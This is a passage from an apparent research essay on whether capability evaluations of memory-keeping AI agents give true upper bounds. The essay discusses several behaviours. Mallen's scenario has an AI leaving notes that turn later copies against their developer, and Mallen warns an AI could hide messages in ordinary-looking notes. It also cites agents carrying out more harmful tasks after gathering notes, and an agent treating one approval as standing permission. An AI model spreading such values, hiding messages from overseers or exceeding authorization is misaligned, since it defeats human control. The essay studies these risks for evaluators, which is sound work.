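The results on changed facts depend heavily on how the researchers built the test. In the first version, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. That loss disappeared after the researchers removed trivial edits from the data and gave partial credit. In the revised test, only the two reinforcement-learning methods clearly improved on the changed facts, both reaching about 0.22.

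In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%. The models and the training material differed, so these figures don't show which method teaches more.

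The comparison is a weak test of CHANNEL because the fine-tuning was light and the test sets were small. In the first three tests, each stage was one pass through 500 examples, or about 16 updates, and the tool-use test set had only 50 questions. But the comparison does show how quickly a change of instructions can raise a score. The forgetting offers little protection, because anyone who had saved the finance version of GEPA's instructions could load it again, so an upper bound has to cover the best set of notes an agent has ever had.

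### Whether training on the notes teaches as much

*Cortex* (2026) offers a way to measure whether training on notes teaches a model as much as reading them does. The context gap is the difference that a set of notes makes:

gap = score with the notes − score without them

A large gap means the model can use the information but still needs the text. Consolidation is training that lets the model recover the gain without the notes. For CHANNEL to hold, worst-case training would have to close the whole gap. Two experiments from fall 2026 come close to testing this, and their results point in opposite directions.

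In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) used a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a cube. Gemma 4 controlled the arm and kept notes on the lessons from its past attempts, each with a camera image. Tu trained add-ons on the attempts made with these notes, then tested them over 100 episodes per setup. Training on the actions and the gist of the lessons raised the success rate by 1 point over training on the actions alone, which could easily be chance. Giving one of the trained models the notes raised its success rate by 34 points without changing its weights. Even the untrained model reached 48% with the notes, while the other trained models reached 19% to 26% without them.

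Tu suggests that training taught the model a correction that works on average, such as always reaching a little further left, while the notes supplied the right correction for each situation. This is the clearest evidence against CHANNEL, but the training was far from a worst case, since it used 992 good examples and a small add-on. Tu considers the test too weak to rule out a useful effect from training. On a harder task, the notes added only 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

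Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, got the opposite result with facts about people. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the conversation histories of eight users and asked 1,438 questions about them:

| How the model remembers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% |
| Software retrieves relevant notes | 47.8% |
| Extracted notes in the prompt | 51.9% |
| Training to imitate a copy that can see the notes | 59.9% |

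The last method works much like *OpenClaw-RL*'s training on hints, with a user's notes in place of the hint. Training the weights this way worked better than giving the model the notes to read, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same material did much worse. An evaluator could therefore reach either conclusion about CHANNEL depending on the training method, and should try several methods before trusting any upper limit they measure.

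The notes were still useful even with the best recipe. The trained model was more likely to invent an answer about something a user had never mentioned, whereas a search of stored notes can return no results. Checking the trained model's answers against the notes added another 6.2 points.

Skills may be harder to move into the weights than facts, because they often require combining several pieces of information. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models can recite facts from ordinary training but fail to combine them. For example, a model might learn in training that a company keeps its backups on a certain server and that the server accepts an old password, without connecting the two facts. It is more likely to connect them if both are in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found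 that models generalize more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers also trained on conclusions that a model had drawn with the material in its prompt. Zweiger and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they trained a model on study notes it had written for itself.

Notes can also contain things the evaluator never had. This is a failure of DATA rather than CHANNEL, but notes make it more likely because they are easy to pass on. In *DuoMem* (2026), a stronger model writes notes on completed tasks, and a weaker agent uses them without any training. Notes for a whole set of tasks usually take a few megabytes. A store can also hold a working program that the agent only has to run. Fine-tuning on hacking exercises wouldn't reproduce a private attack tool that a customer had saved there, although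 an evaluator who had the tool could put it in the test agent's store.

### Memory that takes months to build

Even an evaluator with all the right information might not be able to reproduce what an agent does with that information over a long period. In the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer doubts that fine-tuning can bring out learning that takes place over a month. This doubt has a technical basis. Some models carry an internal state from one step to the next, and the standard algorithms for training them work poorly over very long sequences.

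Evaluators can test an agent that learns through text in more ways than a model with this kind of internal memory, because they can write a set of notes by hand and see how well the agent uses them.

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen doubts that a handwritten store would be realistic, because evaluators could match the size of a real store but might not be able to reproduce the long chain of causes behind it. In a real store, an early note affects how the agent handles a later task, which affects what it writes next and which notes survive. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* repeats the argument and adds that building an equivalent store before release is probably impractical.

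Mallen is mainly worried about values. In Mallen's example, an AI that objects to how its developer treats AIs leaves a note that makes later copies share the objection, until they are willing to act against the company. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear case yet. The same reasoning applies to skill. An agent that learns one attack technique may try harder targets and write better notes about them, so its notes would build on each other in a way that a store of unrelated tips would not.

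Evaluators can get an upper bound without reproducing the chain if they can write notes at least as useful as those it would produce. An expert might write a better hacking manual in a week than an agent would compile in a year of mixed work. This is plausible where experts know more than the agent, but much less so where the agent has surpassed them.

Developers can also use notes from their older products instead of simulated memory. Text notes work with any model that can read them, so evaluators can load a year of an existing agent's notes into its successor before release. The successor would have written different and probably better notes, but the existing agent's notes come from a real sequence of events.

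### Changes in ability and changes in conduct

Notes can make an agent more willing to do harm without making it any better at it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured this in April with seven models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents collected notes from harmless tasks only, some of them with the lesson-writing method that Ouyang and colleagues had developed. The researchers then gave them harmful requests. In a control test, they replaced the notes with longer instructions, to check whether a longer prompt alone would have the same effect. These are the shares of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out:

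| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the notes was responsible. Notes about completing tasks encourage an agent to go ahead with harmful ones, and the agent did so more often when the software retrieved more notes. Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but made the agent less successful at harmless tasks.

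Most of this is a change in conduct, which an upper bound on ability doesn't cover, but some of it is a change in ability. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 5% of GPT-4o's cases in the browser and 39% of Claude's in a simulated household, the main cause was that the notes helped the agent format its commands correctly. Those agents might have been willing to carry out the task before but unable to. Evaluators can separate the two effects by repeating the test on a version of the model without refusals. If notes still raise its score, they have made it more capable.

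*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers from October, describes a related problem in which legitimate information becomes unsafe when reused. For example, an agent might record that an administrator approved one login and later treat the note as standing permission. The agent's skill hasn't changed, but it now does things nobody authorized.

It is uncertain how strongly such habits will build up. According to one reply to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, the pressures that shape a model's text memories during use will be weaker and more benign than those of reinforcement learning. If so, a model that finished training without dangerous values would be unlikely to acquire them from its notes.

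### Reading, capping and deleting notes

Plain-text notes are easier to govern than weights, since developers can look for worrying entries or delete the whole store. Deleting it restores the tested model only if the weights and the surrounding software haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also erase private or outdated information selectively.

Each of these controls has limits. Some memory systems store rows of numbers instead of text, and Cartridges stores information in a trained block that nobody can read. Mallen warns that requiring plain text could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and that an AI could hide a message in ordinary-looking notes.

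Capping the size of the store doesn't cap the agent's ability, because one line containing a working password can help it more than a thousand general tips. Limiting how many notes the agent sees at once has the same weakness.

Deleting a note may not undo its effects if the agent has already used it to write others. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether developers can repair those later notes, or on whether a problem returns once the agent starts learning again. A complete reset removes the affected notes but also erases everything useful in the store. Developers could lose less in a reset by recording which notes led to which, or by keeping several independent stores so that they have to empty only one.

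### Running the evaluation again with a real store

Once an agent has been in use for a few months, evaluators no longer have to guess what its memory will contain. They can copy a real store into a test:

1. Take stores from agents whose work is closest to the dangerous task, along with a random sample of others. Include any programs the agents have saved and the software that retrieves their notes.
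2. Switch off writing, so that the test doesn't change the copy.
3. Remove the model's refusals and run the dangerous tasks with an empty store and then with each real one.
4. Repeat both runs with the weights from worst-case fine-tuning.
5. Switch writing back on for a series of related tasks, to see whether an agent with a mature store also learns faster.
6. If a store raises the score, delete groups of notes and test again to find out which ones matter.

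The developer can automate most of this so that no person has to read customers' notes. Outside evaluators would need either the developer's help or customers who agree to share their notes.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which scored 31% at release and 58% after worst-case fine-tuning, gets these results:

| Weights | Empty store | Real store |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 31% | 44% |
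| After worst-case fine-tuning | 58% | 66% |

The deployed agent scores 44%, so the ceiling of 58% still holds for people who can only use the product. Someone who could both fine-tune the model and load the notes would reach 66%. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, or if the weights leak, 66% is the number to compare with the danger threshold.

If the released model had instead scored 62% with the real store, the ceiling would have failed. To find out why, the evaluators could fine-tune a fresh copy on the contents of the store, using several recipes. If the copy reached 62% with an empty store, the original test had only lacked the right data, and better examples would fix the next test. If no recipe came close to 62%, CHANNEL would be false for this agent, and every later test would have to include its notes.
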